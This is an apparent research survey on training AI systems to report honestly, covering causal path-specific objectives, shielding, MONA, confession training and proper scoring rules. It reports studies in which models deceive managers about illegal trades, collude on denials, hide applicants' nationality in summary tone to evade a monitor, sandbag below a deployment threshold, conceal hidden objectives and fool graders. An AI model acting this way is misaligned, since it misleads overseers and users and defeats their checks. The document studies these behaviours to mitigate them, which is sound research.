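Abdulhai and colleagues model a naive listener, which treats anything the speaker states as true with a probability close to 1. They acknowledge that the measure can understate deception when a listener is sceptical. If the listener rejects a lie, its beliefs don't change and the liar is not penalised.

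A sender can also learn messages that work only with the receiver it trained with. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained a speaker to tell a listener which of three pictures was the target, and rewarded it for the probability that the listener gave to the right one. With a vocabulary of 51,000 word pieces, the speaker and the listener it had trained with got 94% of new games right. With a different listener, the same speaker got 36% right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of its output came from the vocabulary of the original picture descriptions. The first listener had interpreted nonsense confidently, and the speaker had learned to send the nonsense that led this listener to the right picture.

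Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the predictions of up to 30 listeners. These predictions differed on nonsense messages, so the speaker had less to exploit. Sarkar and colleagues had a similar problem and penalised their models for drifting from the language they started with. When the penalty was too weak, the models playing crewmates produced random words.

Training on a simulated receiver can still help people. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a language model answer trivia questions while a second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each answer. They removed the answer from the text the listener saw, so it had to judge mainly by how confident the first model sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome. People accepted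 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original model, and about as many right ones.

The trained model hedged more when it was unsure and gave more detail when it was right. Some of that detail could be false without affecting the score. An invented memory of seeing a film in the cinema would support a correct answer about that film, just as invented sightings helped the crewmates accuse the right player.

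*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the sender's uncertainty more directly. Its model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader uses the paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, applied to the reader's forecast instead of the sender's stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when the forecast matches the true odds, so if the evidence available to the writer makes Green only 60% likely to be guilty, the writer does best by leading the reader to forecast 60%. In tests with both people and language models as readers, the model's paragraphs led to better-calibrated forecasts than paragraphs from models trained for factual accuracy, and the answers were about as accurate.

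### Which truths to score

All these experiments had known correct answers. The game program stored the imposter's identity, the house had five listed features, and the trivia questions came with answers. Chen and colleagues say that extending their method to open-ended tasks would require a way to value information when nobody knows the complete state of the world.

Even a designer who can check every answer has to choose which of the receiver's beliefs to score. If a seller is scored on the buyer's beliefs about five features of a house, and the roof isn't one of them, there is no penalty for lying about the roof. Adding the roof to the list helps, but each new item has to be checked, and the seller can still lie about another feature that isn't on the list.

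A reward that scored more of the receiver's beliefs would still differ from a reward for truthfulness, because receivers draw inferences from what they are told. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. A buyer may wrongly infer that it also has many bedrooms. In their converse example, a small house has many bedrooms, and the seller falsely calls it big. The buyer may then guess the number of bedrooms correctly. Scoring only the buyer's beliefs about bedrooms would penalise the first seller for telling the truth and reward the second for lying.

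## Removing the sender's incentive to influence the receiver

To reward accurate beliefs, a designer has to decide which of the receiver's beliefs to score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids that decision by proposing to train the agent as if its actions had no effect on those beliefs. The agent then gains nothing by making them more or less accurate. This can make honesty the best policy for an agent that can earn reward in other ways, but a sender that earns reward only through the receiver's response has no reason to prefer one message to another.

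### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one item directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the letter game, arrows run from the candidate's ability to the letter, from the letter to the hiring decision, and from the hiring decision to the professor's reward.

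An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing that variable alone to the value it would have had under a different action would change the agent's expected reward. Suppose the professor recommends a weak candidate to a trusting employer. If the letter stayed the same but the employer decided as though it had received no recommendation, the professor's reward would fall by 1, so the professor has an incentive to control the hiring decision.

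An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a causal diagram contains a path of forward-pointing arrows from the agent's action through that variable to its reward. A designer who removes every such path removes the incentive, without having to predict how the agent would have exploited it.

### Training on the permitted effects

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy for a motivated agent to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example, because rewarding a system for giving people any particular beliefs may be unethical.

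To leave out the effects that travel along forbidden paths, a path-specific objective compares each action with a default. Let a be the action under evaluation, ā the default action and Z the delicate variable. Apart from a constant, the agent maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had after the default action. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses U(a, Z(a)), so it also rewards the agent for whatever the action does to Z.

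The designer chooses the delicate variable and draws the causal diagram. For each action the agent tries, the training program estimates how the delicate variable would have developed under the default. It then calculates the reward using this estimate in place of the real value, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy as usual. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would reopen the causal path from the action through the delicate variable to the reward.

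Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the estimate. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates what would have happened if a trusted policy had acted instead of the agent, but this requires a good simulator. A state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule for how the variable usually changes. The simplest option is to hold the variable at its current value, which suits variables that change slowly. For a news recommender, the trusted policy might show articles at random, the rule might be that readers' favourite topics become slightly more popular at each step, and the fixed value would be readers' present tastes.

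### An ice-cream cone and a news feed

In the first test, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It earns 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short way. The agent can push this person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10.

The path-specific agent takes the long way and earns a reward of 1. It was trained on rewards calculated as if the person were still on the path, so barging could never make the short way worth taking. The lower score is intended, because the reward left out the harm to the person. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would earn −1.

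The path-specific agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path either. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

The second test used a simulated news feed built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Neural networks choose among ten types of article for ten types of user and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the program copies the best networks over the worst, which favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but let the networks increase how often users visit.

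Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them, and an accurate recommender shifted them faster because it showed people the same topics more often.

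### Harm without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate variable makes an agent safe only if that variable is stable, and users' tastes in the news feed example were not stable.

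The damage can be systematic if, for example, the articles a reader finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that gets clicks by showing interesting articles will then radicalise the reader, even though its objective does not reward it for doing so. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced a broader term, impact incentive, which covers such predictable side effects. It is hard to prove that a variable is stable, though one bad example can show that it is unstable.

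### Why experiments alone are not enough

If the agent acts only once, an experimenter can measure the values the delicate variable takes after the default action, then hold it at those values and measure the reward for a new action. This method generally fails when effects unfold over several steps.

Suppose an article changes how long a reader stays on a site. A longer visit brings more clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes the reader to more articles that shape their tastes, and the objective should exclude the clicks that result from the change in tastes. To separate the two effects, the designer needs to know how long the same reader would have stayed after the recommended article and after the default one, but an experiment can show the reader only one of the two.

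*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows that experiments cannot identify the effect if the action changes a variable, here the length of the visit, that then affects the outcome along both a permitted path and an excluded one. A simulator can avoid this problem by replaying the same random events under both actions. Outside a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions about how the two outcomes are related. A poor estimate can still remove the incentive if it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent may learn a worse policy.

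### A causal definition of deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used path-specific objectives to prevent deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They needed a definition of deception that a program could check, so they adopted one based only on how agents behave. The definition uses structural causal games, which extend causal diagrams to several agents with their own goals. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) set out these games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

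Under this definition, a sender deceives a receiver about a statement if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
2. the receiver believes the statement, and it is false;
3. the sender does not believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing a policy, meaning that it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

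A professor who recommends every candidate to a trusting employer meets all three conditions when a candidate is weak. If the hire were guaranteed, the professor would be just as willing to write a truthful letter, so the professor intends the hire. The employer hires the candidate, as it would if it saw that the candidate was strong but not if it saw that the candidate was weak, so by the behavioural test the employer believes that the candidate is strong. The professor writes the same letter either way, so by the same test the professor doesn't believe this. A sender that is only a table of Q-values can also deceive in this sense.

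*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that, under the definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause something it cannot influence. If training removes the path from the message to the receiver's decision, the sender cannot choose a message in order to influence that decision. The message may still influence the receiver once the sender is in use, but this influence played no part in selecting the sender's policy.

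### When cutting the path makes a sender honest

Sahbane and colleagues tested this in a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. The opponent sees this action but not the sender's strength, then decides whether to attack. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one. The sender earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the opponent doesn't attack.

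In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the opponent attacks only a sender that retreats. A weak sender therefore gains 1 by defending as if it were strong. If training leaves out the sender's effect on the opponent, retreating becomes the better choice for a weak sender.

| Weak sender's action | Opponent's response | Full reward | Reward without the effect on the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
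| Defend | Does not attack | 2 | 0 |
| Retreat | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

The path-specific sender learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Honesty lowered its average reward from 2.9 to 2.8 and raised the opponent's from 0.9 to 1.

This worked because the rest of the sender's reward favoured the honest action. If weak senders also earned their extra reward of 1 by defending, a path-specific sender would defend every time, and the opponent would still mistake weak senders for strong ones. The definition would not count this as deception, even though the opponent's belief would be just as false, because the sender would no longer intend to affect the opponent's decision.

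### When influence is the only source of reward

In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the sender sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver has to bet on which number it is. The sender normally earns reward when the receiver bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more if the receiver bets on the next number instead (0 comes after 2). An ordinary sender learns to report the next number on those occasions and X otherwise. The receiver does best to follow every report, since 90% of them are correct.

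Here the sender can earn reward only by influencing the bet. Once training removed that incentive, every report had the same value to the sender, so it learned nothing and its reports contained no information about X. A receiver without that information can bet correctly only a third of the time, so it would have been better off with the sender that sometimes deceived it.

The letter game is also of this kind. The professor's letters are cheap talk, so they affect the professor's reward only through the employer's response. Both letters earn 0 if the default employer hires nobody, and 1 if the default employer hires everyone. Whatever default the designer chooses, truthful, reversed and random letters are therefore equally good for the professor.

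Cutting the path removes the gain from lying, so a professor who is already truthful would have no reason to change. It would not give a professor who starts with random letters any reason to make them informative, but even a tiny separate reward for honest reports would then make truthful letters the best choice.

### Shielding against deceptive policies

Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which lets the sender influence the receiver but blocks deceptive policies. Training starts from a reference policy that the designer knows to be safe. When the learning algorithm finds a policy with a higher reward, a program tests it in every possible setting of the game and checks the three conditions for deception. The new policy replaces the reference only if the program finds no deception.

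Shielding and the path-specific objective both produced the best honest policy in the war game, but only shielding did so in the betting game. The shielded sender always reported X, so the receiver could bet correctly every time.

A shield could protect the letter game in the same way. If truthful letters are the reference and the employer hires on recommendation, the check would reject a policy of recommending everyone. But the employer has to know about the shield. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, stress that the effects of a change to a game can depend on which agents know about it before they choose their policies. An employer who doesn't know about the shield will keep hiring nobody, but one who does can trust the letters, and each side then averages 1/3 per candidate.

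The main drawbacks of shielding are that it needs a safe reference policy and has to check every setting. The betting game has only six settings, but a game in which the sender knows 20 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a million. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of settings in larger problems, though a sample could miss a lie the sender rarely tells. Both of their games lasted a single step, and the researchers fixed the receiver's policy in advance. They don't know whether shielding reliably finds good policies in general.

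The check would be harder to run on a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs are less stable and depend more on context than those of people or animals. A tester who changes a scenario to see what a model believes may change the belief itself or prompt the model to play a role.

Intention is also difficult to establish. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that don't. In a stock-trading simulation, a model that has traded on inside information can protect its gains by denying the trade, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false answer equally in both cases, the benefit of lying doesn't explain its preference. In two families of open models, Shkolnikov found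 behaviour that looked deceptive without the proposed deceptive mechanism. In other tests, what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

### Hidden messages and later rewards

The largest of these tests on language models cut a different causal path, the one from an agent's present action to its later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward at each step. To encourage useful planning, an overseer also rewards actions that look likely to help later. The overseer must judge the action itself, not its observed results.

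In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely objected. With MONA, the reward for the summary did not depend on the later decision, and changing the nationality made little difference to the model's performance. Its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

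The hidden messages returned when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, which again let the summary influence the outcome. Even without that mistake, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence whoever approves its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say the method cannot prevent sycophancy in a single reply, such as an answer that matches the user's opinion instead of the truth.

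Such replies may also make people more reliant on an adviser. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that earns approval in each round. The person follows its advice with probability ε, and this reliance changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η (1 − εₜ)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η measures how strongly the latest message encourages it. If reliance starts at 0.5, δ is 0 and η is 0.1, it rises to 0.55 after one round. A flattering message can increase reliance even if it recommends what the person was going to do anyway, so a check on whether each message changes the person's action would miss it.

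In one worked example, the adviser's best policy is to cultivate reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Resetting the memory often enough removes the incentive, because the adviser no longer benefits from the reliance it has built up. A cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose but may leave the incentive in place. Oberman's results are mathematical, and the model assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done without it.

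### Blocking pressure but not evidence

The betting game showed the drawback of removing all influence, helpful or harmful. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to be more selective, although they block influence on the sender's report instead of the report's influence on others. They want a language model to change its answer when a user provides evidence but not when the user merely insists.

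Their method runs the model on two prompts, the original and a version that removes the pressure but keeps the evidence. It then replaces part of the model's internal state in the first run with the corresponding part from the second. The second run resembles a policy baseline because it shows what the model would have reported under a default condition.

Yang and Yeung tested the method on puzzles in which a user's disagreement counted as evidence if the user was reliable and as pressure if not. Without the method, a model with 7 billion parameters kept its answer under pressure in 28% of cases and updated correctly on evidence in 88%. With the method, both figures were 100%. When trained only to resist pressure, the model also kept its answer under pressure in 100% of cases, but it updated correctly on evidence in only 1%.

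The method also worked on more natural multiple-choice questions in three families of models. These models had abandoned their answers under pressure 58% to 90% of the time, and the method prevented every such change. They also accepted reliable corrections more often. A version that needs only one run was less effective on the puzzles, scoring 73% for resisting pressure and 97% for updating.

The method must remove the pressure without removing evidence, which is hard when the same sentence contains both. It also uses the model's answer without pressure as the standard. If training has already taught a professor to recommend weak candidates to get them hired, the professor will recommend them with or without pressure, and the method will not correct the false letter.

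## Rewarding honest reports separately from the task

A professor that learned in training to recommend weak candidates might still admit this afterwards if it were not penalized for the admission. Some AI developers are trying to get such admissions from models by having a model do its task and then report on what it did. They reward the report only for its honesty.

In the letter game, suppose the designer asks the professor after each hiring decision whether the letter was truthful, and rewards an honest answer with ρ. The professor earns 1 if the employer trusts a false recommendation. If he then admits the lie, he gets 1 + ρ in total. If he denies it and the designer detects this, he gets only 1. The professor therefore does best by lying in the letter and telling the truth in the report. The employer still loses 1 on every weak hire, but the designer learns which letters were false.

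### How OpenAI trained a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method of this kind, tested on a version of the GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a user, a system message (an instruction from the developer) asks it for a report called a confession. The model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A second model then grades the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

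During training, this grade affects only the confession. The main answer receives a separate reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, which the confession cannot change. Like a path-specific objective, this setup removes a causal path, here the one from the report to the task reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated can report itself, receive a reward for doing so and keep the reward it got by cheating.

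In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes an 11-word greeting and puts "(12)" after it, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it did not meet the word counts.

### How often the model owned up

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke it into scheming, cheating on tests, disobeying instructions or making up facts. Averaged over these tasks, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

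The 4.4% average is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its misdeeds, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%. The average alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to confess when it misbehaves.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because those reports were already mostly accurate. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report breaking an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. These reports are better, but fewer statements of uncertainty don't necessarily mean that the model has stopped lying.

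Results varied between tests. In one, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Its confessions there appeared to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that, because confessions have a rigid structure, a model could report honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

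According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that miscounts the words in a sentence and reports that it followed the instruction is still being honest. A lower reward may teach it to check its work more carefully if the grader notices the error, but a grader that makes the same mistake will reward the false report.

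### When the grader can be fooled

The grader has no record of what the model really did wrong, so it can be taken in by a false confession as well as by a false answer. What matters is whether lying to it works better than telling the truth. Let h be the probability that it accepts an honest admission and a the probability that it accepts a denial. If an accepted report earns ρ, honesty is the better policy when

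ρh > ρa, or simply h > a.

In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it does best to cheat. If it then denies cheating, it might have a 50% chance of being believed. But if it confesses, it can easily show how it tricked the tests, and the grader can easily check this, so h is likely to be well above 0.5.

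OpenAI tested this reasoning on word-count tasks by using the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. A model trained only on the weak task reward might also have admitted its tricks when asked, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

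The word-count task also suits the method, because anyone can check an admission by counting the words. OpenAI calls it a key assumption that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. Where a denial would convince the grader more than an admission would, the same training would teach the model to deny. A grader that accepts every admission would reward a model for confessing to things it hadn't done.

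### Models with instructions to keep a secret

OpenAI designed its tests to provoke misbehaviour in the main answer, which doesn't necessarily give a model a reason to lie about the misbehaviour later. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 such a reason by assigning it an objective and telling it to keep that objective secret. As a tutor, for example, it had to get the user's email address, and as a travel assistant, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

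Beforehand, Li and colleagues had trained the model on 770 short dialogues. In each, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a school-level question and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. This was supervised training, in which the model imitates examples, so there was no separate reward for honesty. The honesty still carried over to questions about hidden objectives. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases without one. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

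The training did not make the model less likely to carry out its hidden objective, and as a side effect it taught the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit to them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported in 2026 that a model trained this way got 43% of a set of factual questions wrong, compared with 9% for the original model. The questions had been chosen because the original model could answer them.

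Chaurasia and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model to admit its own mistakes instead of ones they had supplied. The error rate fell to 11%, but the honesty carried over poorly. In one test, they instructed the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. A model trained on supplied errors confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without training. They tested several explanations and found little support for any. They used only GPT-4.1, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

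### Teams that conceal an illegal trade

A team of agents can also agree on a false report. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated investment firm. The agents receive a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip that the company is about to merge. They can illegally trade on the tip. They then explain their decision to a manager, who later asks whether they knew about the merger in advance.

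In the single-agent version, one model does everything. In the team version, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides whether to trade and reports to the manager. The researchers tested seven open models with four sets of instructions, ranging from an order to act ethically to encouragement to lie and break the law for profit. They combined these with five kinds of pressure:

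- **Existential pressure:** missing the profit target would bring layoffs, closure and possibly the deletion of the agent.
- **High detection risk:** regulators are watching closely.
- **Low detection risk:** similar trades have gone unpunished.
- **Strong prior refusal:** the agent has already rejected the tip on ethical and legal grounds.
- **Weak prior refusal:** the agent has already rejected the tip, but mainly for fear of getting caught.

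Single agents traded on the tip in 35% of runs and teams in 68%. Once they had traded, both concealed the reason in about 91% of cases. Teams therefore produced more deceptive reports mainly because they made more illegal trades. In 62% of all runs, the team traded, sent a deceptive report and kept up the deception when the manager asked about it. In one run, the agents privately agreed to "deny, deny, deny" before they replied.

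### Two stages of honesty training

Onyame and colleagues first trained each model on 10,000 examples of honest behaviour, such as disclosing a harmful instruction or acknowledging an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading.

The second stage was on-policy distillation, in which one model (the student) writes replies and learns from a second model (the teacher). At each point in a reply, both models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, using the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as the influence reward to measure the gap. The student gets this feedback on text it would actually write, whereas supervised examples may never put it in the situations where it tends to lie. The teacher was the smallest model in the student's family, after its own honesty training, so it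 was weaker than four of the seven students and the same size as the other three.

In teams, deceptive reporting fell from 62% to 32% of runs after the first stage. Persistent deception fell from 62% to 30% after the first stage and to 15% after the second. For single agents, persistent deception fell from 31% to 16% and then to 6%. The second stage did more than supply extra data. When the researchers used all the examples for supervised training of one small model, its teams still deceived persistently in 26% of runs under existential pressure, compared with 7% after both stages.

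Most of the improvement came from fewer illegal trades. After the first stage, teams traded in 37% of runs and concealed the reason in 32%, so they still hid about 86% of their illegal trades. The pattern was similar under existential pressure, averaged over the four sets of instructions:

| Teams under existential pressure | Traded on the tip | Sent a deceptive report | Kept deceiving when questioned | Share of trades concealed in the report |
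|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96% | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| After supervised training | 65% | 55% | 51% | 84% |
| After distillation | 45% | 37% | 28% | 83% |

The training raised the share of teams that admitted the truth under questioning after sending a deceptive report from almost none to about a quarter. A manager who relied on the first report would still have missed about five illegal trades in six. The effect on behaviour was the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Their model became much more honest about its hidden objectives but pursued them as often as before.

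Instructions still affected deception after training. Under existential pressure, persistent deception fell from 80% to 3% in teams ordered to act ethically, but only from 87% to 37% in teams encouraged to be ruthless. For one of the seven models, persistent deception in teams rose slightly after the second stage, from 10.8% to 11.7%.

The training examples had nothing to do with trading, so the honesty carried over to an unseen setting. But every test used the same basic story about a merger, and Onyame and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to other tasks. Another model judged whether the reports were deceptive, and a person agreed with it on every run they checked, but all of those runs came from before the training.

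### When an honest report has consequences

The trading agents got no separate reward for their reports, and the manager in the story could act on an admission. Confession training removes that kind of cost, but only as far as the training rewards are concerned. If an admission costs the model c in some other way, honesty is the better policy only when

ρ(h − a) > c.

If ρ is 1, h is 0.9 and a is 0.5, the model does best to confess as long as c is below 0.4.

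Confessions and answers come from the same network, so training that improves one can affect the other even if their rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off during the model's main task, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that task.

Even with a separate adapter, developers can still act on what the model confesses. They could repair a test that it admitted cheating on, which would remove the reward for cheating in future. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not teach the model to avoid confessing for this reason, since the reward is lost after the episode in which it confessed. But if developers took away the reward for each answer that the model admitted was dishonest, confessing would directly reduce its reward. Developers might also favour versions of the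 model that confess less, even unintentionally, if they took a lack of confessions as a sign of good behaviour.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a similar problem in a mathematical model of an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that a task is impossible. A penalty for detected cheating can lead the agent to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Rewarding honest reports can prevent this if a report earns a higher reward than hidden cheating, but someone has to check some of the reports so that the agent doesn't call difficult tasks impossible. Hochberg notes that OpenAI leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an answer, because penalising those answers could teach models to hide their misbehaviour.

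The separation is hardest to maintain when the person who needs the report also makes the decision. If the employer reads the professor's report before hiring, a professor who admits to a false letter loses the hire, so c is 1. With the same chances of acceptance as before, admitting it would be worthwhile only if ρ were above 2.5.

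## Scoring reported probabilities against outcomes

A grader who reads a confession may still believe a convincing denial. If the facts eventually come out, a designer can instead ask the sender for a probability and score it against what happened. In the letter game, the professor might write that a candidate has a 60% chance of being strong, and the designer would later find out whether the candidate was strong. Suppose for now that the professor earns only this score and has no stake in the hire.

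### Why an honest probability scores best

A proper scoring rule is a score for a reported probability whose expected value is best when the report equals the reporter's real belief. Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the professor simply loses the distance between the report and the truth. For a candidate with a 60% chance of being strong, a report of q then costs an average of

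0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q.

This is lowest at q = 1, so the professor should claim to be certain. The speaking reward in the Among Us experiment encouraged false certainty for the same reason.

Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on checking weather forecasts. If a statement is true with probability p and the sender reports q, the expected squared error is

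p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. A professor who believes the chance is 60% loses 0.24 on average by reporting 60% and 0.40 by reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals ln q if the statement is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, so the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

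Squared error and the logarithmic score differ most when a sender is confident and wrong. If the sender reports a probability of 0.99 for a false statement, the squared error is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.9999, the squared error is still just under 1, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. Because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, programs that use it usually cap the reported probability a little below 1.

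A proper score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. A professor who reports 1/3 for every candidate is perfectly calibrated, because one candidate in three is strong, but the employer can't use the reports to tell which candidates are strong. The squared error of these reports averages 2/9, compared with zero for a professor who reports 1 for every strong candidate and 0 for every weak one.

Experimenters usually measure calibration separately. They sort answers into groups, often ten, by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. An error of 0.1 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points on average.

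### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model scored this way never gains by admitting ignorance instead of guessing. A random guess at somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the reward, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

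They propose telling the model how much an error costs. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the question. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. With t at 0.75, for example, an error costs 3. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise, whatever the threshold. A tester can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

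Telling leading models of late 2025 the penalty for errors did not make them cautious enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

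Training on these rules was also difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, stated a random threshold in each training question and rewarded the model accordingly. The model learned to refuse more often, but the threshold had little effect on when it refused, and it refused too much even when errors carried no penalty.

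They had more success when the model stated its confidence q and the program applied the threshold afterwards. In this version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering is still worthwhile only if p is above t. The program counts the model as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above it, then averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer gets

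q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one gets −q + (q − q²) = −q². In both cases, this is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The Brier score therefore emerges from a quiz whose penalty the model doesn't know in advance.

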